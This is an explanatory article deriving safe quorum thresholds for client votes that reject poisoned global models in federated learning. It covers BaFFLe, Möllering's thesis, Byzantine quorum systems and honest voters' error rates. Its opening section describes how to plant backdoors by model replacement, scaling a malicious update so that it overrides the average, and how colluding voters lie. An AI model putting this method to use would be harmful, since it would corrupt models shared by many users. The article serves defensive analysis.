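# Quorum thresholds for rejecting model updates by client vote when some voters may be malicious

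## What do the clients vote on, and how can a lying voter do harm?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many people's devices. The usual example is a phone keyboard that learns to suggest the next word from what people type, which few of them would want to upload. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In their scheme, each device trains on its own data, and a central server averages the resulting changes into a shared model, the global model. The data stays private, but every participant can influence the global model, including any malicious ones. One defence is a vote. The server asks a sample of clients (the participating devices) to test each new global model on their private data, and discards the model if enough of them report that it looks tampered with.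 Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) made this vote the core of their defence in *BaFFLe*, and named the number of such reports needed to reject a model the quorum threshold, q.

### One round of training, and how to poison it

A round begins when the server draws some clients at random and sends them the current global model. Each client trains the model further on its own data and returns an update, which is the difference between its trained copy and the model it received. With N clients in all, k of them training in this round, G the current model and L₁ … Lₖ the trained copies, the server computes the new model as

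G′ = G + (λ/N) · [(L₁ − G) + … + (Lₖ − G)]

where λ, the global learning rate, sets how far one round moves the model. At λ = N/k the average of the trained copies replaces G outright. The clients' data differ in amount and in kind, so their updates differ a good deal even when everyone is honest.

A backdoor makes a model give wrong outputs on inputs an attacker has chosen, while it behaves normally on all others. A global model is poisoned if a malicious client has inserted a backdoor into it. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made an image classifier label cars in front of a striped wall as birds, and made a word predictor finish certain sentences with a word of the attacker's choice. Both backdoors work without anyone altering the photograph or sentence. The attacker can measure success by backdoor accuracy, the share of chosen inputs that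 get the intended wrong label, but a defender can't measure it because only the attacker knows which inputs to try.

Training on mislabelled pictures and submitting the result achieves little, since the average dilutes one bad update among many good ones and later rounds wash out the rest. Bagdasaryan and colleagues got around the dilution with a technique they call model replacement. Suppose the attacker wants the global model to become X, a version that contains the backdoor. The attacker submits

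L = G + (N/λ) · (X − G)

so that the update is the wanted change multiplied by N/λ. The server then multiplies it by λ/N, the two factors cancel, and the new model is X plus whatever the honest clients contributed. Near the end of training the honest updates roughly cancel one another, so what remains is close to X. In their image experiments, with 100 clients and λ = 1, the scaling factor was 100. One malicious client in one round took backdoor accuracy to almost 100%, from where it declined gradually, and accuracy on the main task did not suffer. Even a word-prediction backdoor that they considered a poor one still worked more than 20 rounds later.

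This single-shot result may not fully carry over to other settings. Möllering, in *Thwarting Semantic Backdoor Attacks in Privacy Preserving Federated Learning*, a 2019 master's thesis, tried the attack on a simpler network. In her runs with green cars as the trigger, a scaling factor of 20 planted a stronger backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy by about 30%, which any server would notice. A factor of 10 barely affected the main task but planted a weaker backdoor. Both backdoors faded quickly, so she had a malicious client attack in every tenth round, about as often as a draw of 10 clients from 100 would pick it. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) likewise describes model replacement as potentially highly effective but less realistic in practical systems, and *XMAM* (2022) describes how attackers came to use colluding groups that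 poison over several rounds instead. Collusion matters more for the vote than for the poisoning, because one client may be enough to insert a backdoor, but a group will also have members among the voters.

### Why the server tests the global model

Many federated systems deliberately make it impossible to inspect individual updates, because an update can reveal the data behind it. This also prevents them from finding and dropping strange updates, such as one a hundred times its natural size. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a word predictor with at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary. Training changes that parameter only if the user typed the word, so the non-zero entries of an update show which words the user typed.

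Secure aggregation is a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have updates 3, 5 and 4, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. The first and second share the mask 40, the first and third share 25, and the second and third share 60. The first client sends 3 + 40 + 25 = 68. The second sends 5 − 40 + 60 = 25. The third sends 4 − 25 − 60, which is 19 modulo 100. Each number on its own looks random, but they add up to 112, which is 12 modulo 100, the true sum of the updates. The full protocol does this for vectors with millions of entries and still recovers the sum when up to a third of the clients drop out midway.

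Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that a server using secure aggregation can't tell whether the sum includes a malicious update or who sent it. They also doubt that letting the server inspect individual updates would help, since honest updates already vary widely and an attacker can train a poisoned one to stay within the normal range.

That leaves the global model, which the server does see, to be tested. The server could test it alone, but it may have little data. Andreina and colleagues also turned to the clients because an attacker can tune a poisoned model to behave well on every clean picture the attacker has, but can't check it against pictures on other people's phones. The voters don't need to have any backdoor inputs. In the BaFFLe experiments none of them did, and the test relied on the backdoor's side effects on ordinary data.

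### The feedback loop

BaFFLe adds a validation phase to each round of training:

1. The server draws n clients uniformly at random to act as validating clients, or voters.
2. It sends each of them the new global model and a history of recently accepted models.
3. Each voter tests the new model on its private data and returns 0 for "clean" or 1 for "poisoned". A 1 is a negative vote.
4. The server counts the negative votes. If there are at least q, it rejects the model; otherwise it accepts it.
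5. After a rejection the server goes back to the previous model and starts a new round from there.

Some voters may never answer, since phones can go offline. Andreina and colleagues suggest that the server can then accept the model by default unless it receives q negative votes, which makes silence equivalent to a vote for the model. Rejecting a model also discards the honest updates from that round, because the server knows only the sum of the updates and cannot remove the bad one. The server doesn't learn which client poisoned the model either, so that client remains eligible for selection in the next round.

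The test in step 3 can be any method that returns a verdict. In BaFFLe, the voter measures two error rates for each class: how often the model mislabels members of that class, and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it. The voter then calculates the change in each rate from the last accepted model to the new one, which gives twenty numbers for ten classes, and does the same for every consecutive pair of models in the history. Honest training on a mature model changes these error rates only slightly, while a fresh backdoor tends to raise the errors for one or a few classes. To judge whether the new list of changes is unusual, the voter uses the Local Outlier Factor, a standard score of how isolated a point is compared with its nearest neighbours, and votes against the model if the score is higher than the average for the latest accepted models. An honest voter can easily get this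 wrong. A client with a dozen pictures of cars sees its error rate for cars rise by about eight percentage points when the model mislabels one more of them, and a client with no pictures from the affected classes may see no change when a backdoor is added. Andreina and colleagues consider some mistaken honest votes unavoidable when clients hold uneven data.

If the loop ran exactly as listed, every round would need an extra exchange of messages, because the server would have to collect verdicts before sending out a model for further training. BaFFLe avoids this by having the same clients do both jobs. Clients selected to train in the next round first test the model from the last round. If a client finds the model clean, it starts training at once and sends its verdict with its update. If it finds the model suspicious, it sends only the rejection. The clients still have a lot to download.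 With models of about 10 MB and a history of about 20 of them, each selected client has to fetch around 200 MB, which Andreina and colleagues think compression could cut to about 20 MB. The double role also helps an attacker, because a malicious client can lie about the last model and poison the next one in the same round.

The loop first appeared in Möllering's thesis, a year before BaFFLe, and clients already had a double role, returning either a flag or an update. The server went back to the previous model when at least e clients objected, so e is the quorum threshold. Möllering set it to 3 out of 10 so that a few honest clients could reject an update, and left the tuning to future work. She also noted that the loop fits secure aggregation easily, because the server can treat clients that object as if they had dropped out. But when the objectors fall short of the quorum, their absence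 can give malicious clients a larger share of the next update. Suppose the server draws ten clients, three of them malicious, and requires five negative votes. If four honest clients object and the malicious ones do not, the model stands, and the malicious clients supply three of the six updates that go into the next one.

### Two ways to lie

Möllering warned that the loop gives "voting power" to clients under an attacker's control. The server cannot check a vote because it has no copy of the data the vote is based on, so a malicious voter can lie to reject a good update or accept a bad one.

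Voting against a clean model pushes the server towards a wrongful rejection. When liars cause this deliberately, it is a denial-of-service attack. Each success wastes a round of training, and if they can repeat it every round, the model never improves. Voting for a poisoned model pushes the server towards a missed poisoning. If the server accepts the model, the backdoor stays in the model that everyone uses, and the poisoned model joins the history that voters use to judge later models. Later honest training may erase the backdoor, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as a success if the backdoor works well for even a single round.

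Raising the threshold q makes it harder for malicious voters to get a clean model rejected, but easier for them to get a poisoned one accepted. Suppose 3 of 10 voters are malicious. If the model is clean, they cast three negative votes and need honest voters to mistakenly cast any further votes needed to reach q. If the model is poisoned, they cast no negative votes and need enough honest voters to miss the backdoor to keep the count below q.

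| q | Honest false alarms needed to block a clean model | Honest oversights needed to pass a poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 0 |

At q = 3, the liars can veto every clean model without help. At q = 8, they can pass every poisoned one, even if all seven honest voters spot the backdoor. Between these values, each increase of one in q means the liars need one more honest mistake to block a clean model and one fewer to pass a poisoned one, so the two columns always add up to five. Andreina and colleagues express the two limits as inequalities on q.

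The table assumes that the lying voters collude, which BaFFLe's threat model allows. The attacker controls several clients, which may depart from the protocol in any way and change their behaviour from round to round. These clients share what they know, so a malicious voter can learn from the others whether the model under vote carries their backdoor, and vote accordingly. The strongest attacker that Andreina and colleagues consider also knows q and the length of the history. It does not have the honest clients' data, so it runs the clients' test on its own data to build a poisoned model that should pass.

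The threat model assumes that the server draws clients at random, averages their updates correctly and counts their votes as received. Möllering states explicitly that the attacker cannot influence the selection or the averaging. This assumption is compatible with secure aggregation, which guards against a server that follows the rules but tries to learn about its users. A server that invented votes would defeat the scheme whatever the value of q.

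Finally, Andreina and colleagues assume that the number of malicious voters, m (n_M in their notation), is less than n/2 in every round. This condition applies to the clients the server happens to draw, so an honest majority in the whole population does not guarantee it.

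## Which thresholds are safe if every honest client judges correctly?

If every honest voter can always tell a poisoned model from a clean one, the limits on q depend only on how many voters are honest and how many are malicious. Real voters make mistakes, which narrow the choice of q further.

If the model is clean, none of the n − m honest voters votes against it, so the only negative votes come from the malicious voters, who can cast at most m. The server therefore always accepts the model if q is at least m + 1. If q is m or lower, the malicious voters can block it by all voting against it.

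If the model is poisoned, all n − m honest voters object. The liars cannot remove those votes, so the worst they can do is add none of their own. The server still rejects the model if q is at most n − m. If q is any higher, the honest votes fall short and the liars get the model through. Putting the two limits together gives

m + 1 ≤ q ≤ n − m

If m of the n voters are liars, a threshold of q rejection votes is safe when m + 1 ≤ q ≤ n − m. Liars can then neither get a good update rejected nor prevent the rejection of a poisoned one. With 10 voters and 3 liars, the safe range is 4 to 7. The range contains n − 2m values, because each additional liar removes one value from each end. A safe threshold therefore exists only if n ≥ 2m + 1, which means that a majority of the drawn voters must be honest, as Andreina and colleagues assume.

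No other way of combining the votes would avoid this limit. Suppose ten voters split evenly, with group A calling the model clean and group B calling it poisoned. The server would see the same votes whether the model was clean and group B was lying or the model was poisoned and group A was lying, so any verdict it gives is wrong in one of the two cases. To do better, it needs information from outside the vote, such as the voters' past behaviour or a reason to think that the members of one group could not all be malicious.

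### How many liars each threshold tolerates

A server rarely knows m, but it does know n and q, and the same inequalities give the number of liars that a chosen q can withstand. Blocking a clean model takes q liars, so the vote tolerates q − 1 of them. Passing a poisoned model takes enough liars to leave fewer than q honest voters, so the vote tolerates n − q. For ten voters:

| q | Liars tolerated against denial of service (q − 1) | Liars tolerated against missed poisoning (n − q) | Smaller of the two |
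|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The smaller number peaks at 4, when q is 5 or 6. These two thresholds differ only when there are five liars. At q = 5, five liars can block clean models, but the five honest voters can still reject a poisoned one. At q = 6, five liars can pass a poisoned model but can't block a clean one.

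With n voters, the most liars any threshold can tolerate is (n − 1)/2, rounded down. An odd number of voters has one best threshold, (n + 1)/2, and an even number has two, n/2 and n/2 + 1. Nine voters with q = 5 tolerate four liars. Adding a tenth voter doesn't raise that number and only allows a choice of which failure to risk. Adding an eleventh raises it to five.

Möllering's threshold of 3 votes to reject out of 10 is well below half. It catches a poisoned model even if seven of the voters are malicious, but three malicious voters are enough to stop training by rejecting every update.

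### An off-by-one error in BaFFLe

Andreina and colleagues arrive at the correct range, m < q ≤ n − m, but make a small error in deriving it. To keep malicious clients from outvoting the honest clients who object to a poisoned model, they require m ≤ n − q + 1. This rearranges to q ≤ n − m + 1, which allows a quorum one vote larger than the number of honest clients.

With n = 10, m = 3 and q = 8, the condition holds, since 3 ≤ 3, but the seven honest voters cannot reach the threshold, so the server accepts the poisoned model. The error also makes an even split look safe. With five malicious voters among ten and q = 6, both 5 < 6 and 5 ≤ 5 hold, although no threshold can work in that case. Another version of the same paper has the correct strict inequality, m < n − q + 1. The error was probably introduced in rewriting, when "less than" became "at most", and it does not affect anyone who uses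 the final range.

### Counting votes in favour instead

Such slips are easy to make because the same rule can take several forms. A server might accept a model once p voters pass it, rather than reject it once q voters object. It then rejects whenever p − 1 voters or fewer pass the model, and if all n vote, that means at least n − p + 1 objections. The conversion is

q = n − p + 1

Requiring 7 of 10 votes to accept is the same as q = 4, and requiring 4 of 10 is the same as q = 7. The safe range for p is also m + 1 to n − m, but the conversion reverses the order, because requiring more votes to accept a model means that fewer objections are enough to reject it.

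"Majority" is ambiguous when n is even. Accepting on a majority of ten means p = 6 and so q = 5, while rejecting on a majority means q = 6. The two rules differ only on a five–five tie, which is the case that separates the two best rows of the table. A server that rejects on "more than four" objections has q = 5, not 4.

### Voters who do not answer

The analysis above assumes that the server receives all n verdicts. BaFFLe's basic algorithm waits for every verdict, so a malicious voter can stall a round by never answering. With the default acceptance that Andreina and colleagues suggest, the server would in practice set a deadline and then count each missing verdict as a vote for the model. It could often decide sooner, because q objections are enough to reject the model and n − q + 1 votes for it are enough to accept it.

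This gives the liars no new weapon, since a malicious voter that stays silent about a clean model only wastes a vote that it could have used to block it. Honest silence does matter. If d honest voters fail to answer, a poisoned model draws only n − m − d objections, and the safe range shrinks to

m + 1 ≤ q ≤ n − m − d

which contains a value only if n ≥ 2m + d + 1. With ten voters and three liars, one silent honest voter leaves 4 to 6, two leave 4 and 5, three leave only 4, and four leave nothing. A silent honest voter costs one value, at the top of the range, where a liar costs two. The threshold that copes best with silence is therefore the lowest safe one, m + 1, and not the one in the middle.

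A server can instead require p votes to accept an update, which treats silence as an objection. The n − m − d honest voters who answer must be able to pass a clean model on their own, so p can be at most n − m − d. It must also be at least m + 1 to stop the liars from passing a poisoned one. This rule needs the same number of voters as default acceptance, but silent voters now raise the lowest safe value of q instead of lowering the highest. With three liars and two silent honest voters out of ten, p must be 4 or 5. The formula q = n − p + 1 still holds if the server counts each silent voter as an objector, and it gives q = 7 or 6. Under default acceptance, q had to be 4 or 5. The two defaults have no safe threshold in common in this example, so a server that changes its default without changing its threshold can lose its protection.

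#### When the server cannot wait

A deadline protects the vote only if the honest clients who are online can meet it. Much of distributed systems theory instead assumes an asynchronous network, in which a message may take any length of time to arrive. The server then cannot tell a slow client from one that will never reply. Since the m malicious clients may never reply, a server that waits for more than n − m replies may wait forever, so it has to act once it has n − m.

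The m missing voters may, however, all be honest and slow, while every liar has answered. The n − m replies then include m from liars and only n − 2m from honest voters. A poisoned model draws n − 2m objections, q must still be at least m + 1, and so

n ≥ 3m + 1

This is the earlier bound with d = m. Ten voters with three liars just meet it. The server acts on seven replies, four of them honest, so q = 4 is the only safe threshold. The same minimum applies to systems that keep several copies of a service consistent. In *A Correctness Proof for a Practical Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant Replication Algorithm*, Castro and Liskov (1999) require 3f + 1 copies to withstand f faulty ones in an asynchronous network.

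Phones go offline far more often than they turn malicious, so it makes sense to count the two separately. Malkhi, Reiter and Wool (2019), in *The Load and Availability of Byzantine Quorum Systems*, do this for servers that store data, allowing for b that lie and a possibly much larger number f that stop responding. Applied to the vote, if up to f voters may fail to answer for any reason, the server acts on n − f replies, of which at least n − f − m are honest. It needs n ≥ 2m + f + 1. With 30 voters, 3 liars and up to 20 missing replies, the server acts on ten, and the safe range is 4 to 7, just as it was for ten voters who all answered. (Drawing 30 clients instead of 10 would normally bring in more liars as well, so the extra voters are not free.)

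#### A fixed count or a share of the replies

A server could avoid a fixed q by rejecting the model when some share of the replies is negative. If r voters reply, including all m liars, the share has to be greater than m/r and no greater than (r − m)/r. Rejecting when at least half object satisfies this whenever r ≥ 2m + 1, and the server does not need to know m. In terms of n, that is again n ≥ 2m + d + 1, so a share tolerates no more silence than the best fixed count does. The two behave differently when too few honest voters answer, as ten voters with three liars show:

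| Silent honest voters | Replies | Reject at q = 4 | Reject at q = 5 | Reject at half of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | 8 | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | 7 | safe | liars can pass poisoned models | safe |
| 4 | 6 | liars can pass poisoned models | liars can pass poisoned models | liars can block clean models |
| 5 | 5 | liars can pass poisoned models | liars can pass poisoned models | liars can do both |

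If the threshold is a fixed count above m, the number of liars, low turnout makes bad models harder to detect but never lets the liars block a clean one. If the threshold is a share of the replies, the liars can reach it more easily as honest voters drop out, and once they outnumber the honest voters who answer, they decide every vote. With a share below half, they can block a clean model even while honest voters outnumber them. For example, if a threshold of 4 out of 10 voters is turned into a 40% rule and only seven voters reply, three objections are enough to reject a model, so three liars can do it alone.

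Under a fixed count with default acceptance, any model passes if hardly anyone votes. A minimum turnout of q + m would fix this, because at least q of the voters who reply would be honest and would reject a poisoned model. But malicious voters could then void a round by not replying, unless the honest voters can reach the minimum without them. That requires n − m − d ≥ q + m. With q at its lowest safe value, m + 1, the requirement is again n ≥ 3m + d + 1.

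### What carries over from Byzantine quorum systems

Researchers worked out most of this arithmetic for storage long before anyone voted on models. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) considers a value copied onto n servers, up to f of which may be Byzantine, meaning they may lie or misbehave in any other way. One client writes the value to a group of servers, called a quorum, and another later reads it from a possibly different quorum. A quorum here is a set of servers, whereas q is a number of objections, but two of the paper's conditions match the limits on q.

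In Malkhi and Reiter's masking quorum systems, the reader believes a value only if at least f + 1 servers return it, because f liars could invent any value that f or fewer servers return. The lower limit, q ≥ m + 1, applies the same rule to objections. Malkhi and Reiter also set an availability condition, which requires some quorum to contain no faulty servers, whichever servers are faulty. As *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains, this keeps liars from halting the system by refusing to take part. If any f servers may be faulty, some quorum must have n − f members or fewer, which corresponds to q ≤ n − m. The availability condition is still standard, and *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (2026) uses it in the same form.

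Their main bounds are stricter because a reader must also find servers that received the latest write. If the writer and the reader each reach n − f servers, the two groups share at least n − 2f. Masking requires an overlap of 2f + 1, so that it contains at least f + 1 correct servers even if f are faulty, which gives n > 4f. If the writer signs the data, a faulty server can withhold the value but can't forge one, so one correct server in the overlap is enough and the requirement drops to n > 3f. If the reader doesn't know f and takes the most common answer, faulty servers can return the same outdated value as correct servers that missed the latest write, and the requirement rises to n ≥ 5f.

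The server sends every voter the model being voted on and asks only about that model, so no honest voter answers from an outdated copy. The overlap condition therefore does not apply. Using the masking bound would require drawing 13 voters to withstand 3 liars, although 7 are enough if all of them answer and 10 are enough if the server has to act on n − m replies.

Signatures don't help the vote in the way they help storage, because a signed verdict proves only who cast it. If a voter could attach a proof that the model was poisoned, q could be 1, since one honest objection would be enough. But such a proof would have to depend on the private data the voter is trying to protect.

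Malkhi and Reiter also allow for faults that come in groups, and this part of their theory does carry over. They list the sets of servers that might fail together, such as machines with the same hardware and software, instead of assuming that any f servers may fail. Suppose that ten voters use phones from three makers, five from the first, three from the second and two from the third, and that an attacker can compromise the phones of only one maker. There may be five liars, so no fixed count is safe. But the server could reject a model when clients from at least two makers object. The liars could then never block a clean model, and honest owners of the other two makes could always reject a poisoned one. The even-split argument doesn't rule this out, because it requires that either half of the voters could be the liars, and here the five phones from the second and third makers cannot all be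 malicious. In general, a safe rule exists if no two of the sets that might fail together cover all the voters, though in practice it is difficult to know those sets.

### Threshold signatures

Threshold signature schemes in cryptography are an even closer match. In these schemes, l players each hold a share of a signing key, and any k of them can sign a message together, but fewer cannot. Shoup (2000), in *Practical Threshold Signatures*, builds one by placing the key on a polynomial of degree k − 1 and giving each player one point on it, since k points determine such a polynomial and k − 1 do not. With t corrupt players, he requires only that k ≥ t + 1 and k ≤ l − t. This is the safe range with l = n, t = m and k = q. The lower limit stops corrupt players from forging a signature, just as it stops malicious clients from forcing a rejection, and the upper limit stops them from blocking a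 signature or a rejection.

Each signature share in Shoup's scheme comes with a proof that the player computed it correctly, so the other players can discard malformed shares. But a corrupt player can still produce a valid share for a false statement, so the scheme needs counting limits for the same reason the vote does.

Earlier work on threshold signature schemes had always set k = t + 1, the lowest value allowed. Shoup also considered higher values, for cases where honest players may disagree about what to sign and someone wants evidence that many of them approved it. If at most t players are corrupt, a signature from k players shows that at least k − t honest ones took part. Likewise, if at most m voters are malicious, a rejection at threshold q shows that at least q − m honest voters objected. With ten voters, three of them malicious, that means at least one honest objection at q = 4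 and at least four at q = 7. If honest voters never err, one honest objection is enough to justify rejecting the update.

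## How do honest mistakes narrow the range of safe thresholds?

Honest voters make mistakes because each one judges the model on a small, uneven dataset. Andreina and colleagues ran some of their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They divided most of its 50,000 training pictures among 100 clients, so each client had about 500 on average, or 50 per class. To imitate real users, they made the split uneven by drawing the shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions. With their setting of 0.9, about one client in five has fewer than ten pictures of any given class, too few to measure the model's error rate on that class reliably.

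The test itself also causes mistakes, because some clean models are bound to have outlier scores above the recent average. When only the server ran the test on CIFAR-10, with a history of 20 models, it flagged 11% to 19% of clean models, although it had at least as much data as a typical client.

The false-alarm rate, a, is the probability that an honest voter objects to a clean model, and the miss rate, b, is the probability that an honest voter passes a poisoned one. The miss rate depends on the attack as well as the voter. In a second set of experiments, on handwritten characters, clients had only about 200 samples each, but every client noticed the backdoor because it mislabelled an entire class. The CIFAR-10 backdoor affected only cars in front of striped walls, so it causes far fewer errors on ordinary data. An attacker can therefore raise b by choosing a narrower backdoor.

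### The range in expected counts

Let h = n − m be the number of honest voters. A clean model draws a·h objections from them on average, and the liars can add m more. A poisoned model draws (1 − b)·h on average, and the liars add none. The threshold has to be above the first total and no higher than the second:

m + a·h < q ≤ (1 − b)·h

When a = b = 0, this is the error-free range. A false alarm raises the lower end, just as an extra lying vote would, and an oversight lowers the upper end. BaFFLe contains neither this range nor the general limit derived from it below, because its formula covers only equal error rates.

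If three of ten voters are malicious and the honest ones make no mistakes, the safe thresholds are 4 to 7. If honest voters err 10% of the time in both directions, the threshold q must satisfy 3.7 < q ≤ 6.3, which leaves 4, 5 and 6. At 20%, the range is 4.4 < q ≤ 5.6, which leaves only 5. At 30%, no threshold works because the lower bound (5.1) exceeds the upper bound (4.9).

These counts are averages, so a threshold inside the range can still have a high chance of failing in any single vote. In the 20% case with q = 5, if honest voters err independently, the liars can block a clean model when at least two of the seven honest voters raise a false alarm, which happens 42% of the time. They can pass a poisoned model when at least three honest voters miss the backdoor, which happens 15% of the time. If all the numbers are ten times larger (100 voters, 30 liars and q = 50), these figures fall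 to about 5% and 3%. Thresholds inside the range therefore become reliable as the number of voters grows. With a threshold outside the range, adding voters eventually makes one of the two failures almost certain.

Honest voters' mistakes are probably not independent, because all the voters test the same model. If a clean model is unusual, many of them may wrongly reject it. This correlation would make it more common for many mistakes to happen at once, without changing the average number.

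### How many liars the vote can withstand

The range is empty once the lower end reaches the upper end. If J stands for 1 − a − b, the condition for a non-empty range is

m < J·h

J is the difference between how often an honest voter objects to poisoned models and how often the same voter objects to clean ones. Statisticians call it Youden's index. It is 1 for a voter who never errs and 0 for one whose verdict has nothing to do with whether the model is poisoned. To offset each liar, the server needs more than 1/J honest voters. Substituting n − m for h turns the condition into a limit on the share of liars:

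m/n < J/(1 + J)

| J | Error rates if a = b | Honest voters needed per liar | Limit on m/n | Most liars tolerated among 10 | Most liars tolerated among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | more than 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 49 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | more than 1.25 | 0.44 | 4 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | more than 2 | 1/3 | 3 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | more than 5 | 1/6 | 1 | 16 |

Small error rates only slightly reduce the number of liars a vote can tolerate. Among 100 voters, the limit is 49 if the honest ones are never wrong and 44 if they are wrong one time in ten. The limit falls faster as J shrinks, and when honest voters are very inaccurate, the tolerable share of liars is close to J.

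The limit on the share of liars depends only on the sum of a and b, so it is the same for honest voters who never raise a false alarm but miss half of all backdoors as for those who make each kind of error a quarter of the time. The safe thresholds differ, though, and q must be a whole number. With 33 liars among 100 voters, the share of liars is below the limit in both cases. The second group can use q = 50, but the first group has no safe threshold because no whole number satisfies 33 < q ≤ 33.5.

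Real clients also differ in their J, and a safe threshold exists when the sum of the honest voters' J values is greater than the number of liars. A client that has no pictures from the affected classes and passes every model adds nothing to this sum. If five of seven honest voters are perfect and the other two are like this client, the vote can withstand four liars, the same number as with the five perfect voters alone.

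### The two meanings of ρ in BaFFLe

Andreina and colleagues allow for honest mistakes with a single number, ρ, but they use it in two opposite senses. Where they introduce it, they describe ρ as the fraction of honest clients who may judge the model wrongly. The range they then derive is

n_M + (1 − ρ)(n − n_M) < q ≤ ρ(n − n_M)

where n_M is m. This makes sense only if ρ is the fraction who judge correctly. At ρ = 1 the formula gives the error-free range, while at ρ = 0 it would require a threshold of zero or less. It is the general range with a = b = 1 − ρ, so it assumes that honest voters raise false alarms exactly as often as they miss backdoors.

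When they turn to their results, ρ is the erring fraction again. They had tested poisoned models built to evade the voters' test, and most of these drew objections from five or more of the ten voters. From this they take ρ = 0.5 as the worst case (although "most" implies that some models did worse) and estimate how many liars the vote can tolerate by requiring

(1 − ρ)(n − n_M) > n_M

For ten voters, this gives n_M < 3.33 at ρ = 0.5 and n_M < 3.75 at ρ = 0.4. The condition accounts for honest voters who miss a poisoned model but not for those who object to a clean one. In effect, it sets b = ρ and a = 0, and J/(1 + J) then gives the same two limits.

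The two versions disagree badly about the same voters. If half of the honest voters err, the first version gives

n_M + 0.5(n − n_M) < q ≤ 0.5(n − n_M)

which is empty even with no liars at all, because honest voters who are wrong half the time in both directions are tossing coins. The second version tolerates three liars among ten. If 40% err, the first version tolerates one liar and the second again tolerates three.

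The true value of a probably lies between 0 and 0.5. The 0.5 comes only from votes on poisoned models, so it is evidence about b, not a, and using it for a would be far too pessimistic. But the server's own false alarms make zero hard to justify. If a were 0.15, near the middle of the server's results, and b were 0.5, J would be 0.35 and the limit would be 2.6 liars among ten. With two liars, the only safe threshold would be q = 4, since 3.2 < q ≤ 4. With three, q would have to be above 4.05 and at most 3.5, so no threshold would be safe. The published limit of 3.33 may therefore be too high by one liar.

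#### Choosing the top of the range

From the first version of the formula, Andreina and colleagues recommend

q = ρ(n − n_M)

with ρ as the correct fraction. They argue that this lets the honest voters reject poisoned models and prevents the mistaken and malicious ones from rejecting clean models. In expected counts it does both, but it is the highest threshold in the range. It protects clean models as well as any threshold in the range can, at the cost of letting more poisoned ones through.

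Suppose that ten voters include two liars, and that honest voters are right 75% of the time. The range is 4 < q ≤ 6, and the formula gives q = 6. At that threshold, the chance of a wrongful rejection is 11% and the chance of a missed poisoning is 32%. At q = 5, the two figures are reversed.

Using more voters doesn't fix this, because a poisoned model gets q objections on average, and the actual number falls below that average nearly half the time. With 100 voters and 20 liars, the formula gives q = 60. At that threshold, the server almost never rejects a clean model but misses 44% of poisoned ones. At q = 50, in the middle of the range, both error rates are below 1%. A threshold in the lower half of the range is better if preventing backdoors matters more than avoiding lost rounds.

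The product ρ(n − n_M) is often not a whole number. With three liars and ρ = 0.8, it is 5.6, so the server has to round down to 5 because 6 is outside the range.

### Can a simple majority work?

Andreina and colleagues also claim that no defence that compares clients' updates or opinions can rely on a simple majority, because honest clients with uneven data make mistakes, which gives malicious clients too large an advantage. The claim is correct if it means that an honest majority among the voters is not enough. With error rates of 0.25, six honest voters cannot reliably outvote four liars, because honest voters must outnumber liars by more than 1/J to one, which is two to one at these error rates.

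As a claim about the threshold, it is wrong whenever the two error rates are equal. The midpoint of the range is the average of its ends:

½ · [m + a·h + (1 − b)·h] = ½ · [n − (b − a)·h]

If a = b, the midpoint of the range is n/2, regardless of how many voters are malicious or how often honest voters err. Mistakes then shrink the range equally from both sides. If n is even, q = n/2 is in the range whenever the range is non-empty. If n is odd, the two whole numbers closest to the midpoint are each half a vote away, and the range contains the upper one if it contains any whole number. So q = n/2, rounded up if necessary, is safe whenever any threshold is. The formula that Andreina and colleagues derive right after making the claim assumes equal error rates, the case in which a majority threshold works best.

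Unequal error rates can rule out a majority threshold. If honest voters miss backdoors (rate b) more often than they raise false alarms (rate a), the range of safe thresholds moves down. With ten voters, two liars, a = 0 and b = 0.5, the range is 2 < q ≤ 4, so the server can use 3 or 4. A threshold of 5 is too high because a poisoned model draws only four objections on average. If a = 0.5 and b = 0 instead, the range is 6 < q ≤ 8, and a threshold of 5 is too low. The estimate of 3.33 liars is based on voters whose b is well above a, and the advice against a majority threshold is sound for such voters.

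The direction in which the range moves depends partly on how strict each voter's test is. A voter who objects only to very high outlier scores raises fewer false alarms but misses more backdoors. If a server lowers a by making the clients' test more lenient, it should also lower q.

### When votes stop carrying information

So far, the limit J/(1 + J) applies to a threshold on the number of objections. If the liars know whether the model is poisoned, no other rule based on the votes alone can reliably tolerate more liars.

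Suppose that the server draws voters from a very large population in which a share ε is malicious. Each vote then comes from a liar with probability ε, independently of the others. If liars object to every clean model and pass every poisoned one, the probability that a given vote is an objection is

- (1 − ε)·a + ε for a clean model
- (1 − ε)·(1 − b) for a poisoned model

These are equal when ε = (1 − ε)·J, or ε = J/(1 + J). The votes then follow the same distribution whether the model is clean or poisoned, so the server gains nothing by counting them. With a = b = 0.25, this happens when a third of the population is malicious. On a clean model, objections from honest voters make up a sixth of all votes and objections from malicious voters make up a third, for a total of half. On a poisoned model, only honest voters object, and their objections also make up half of all votes.

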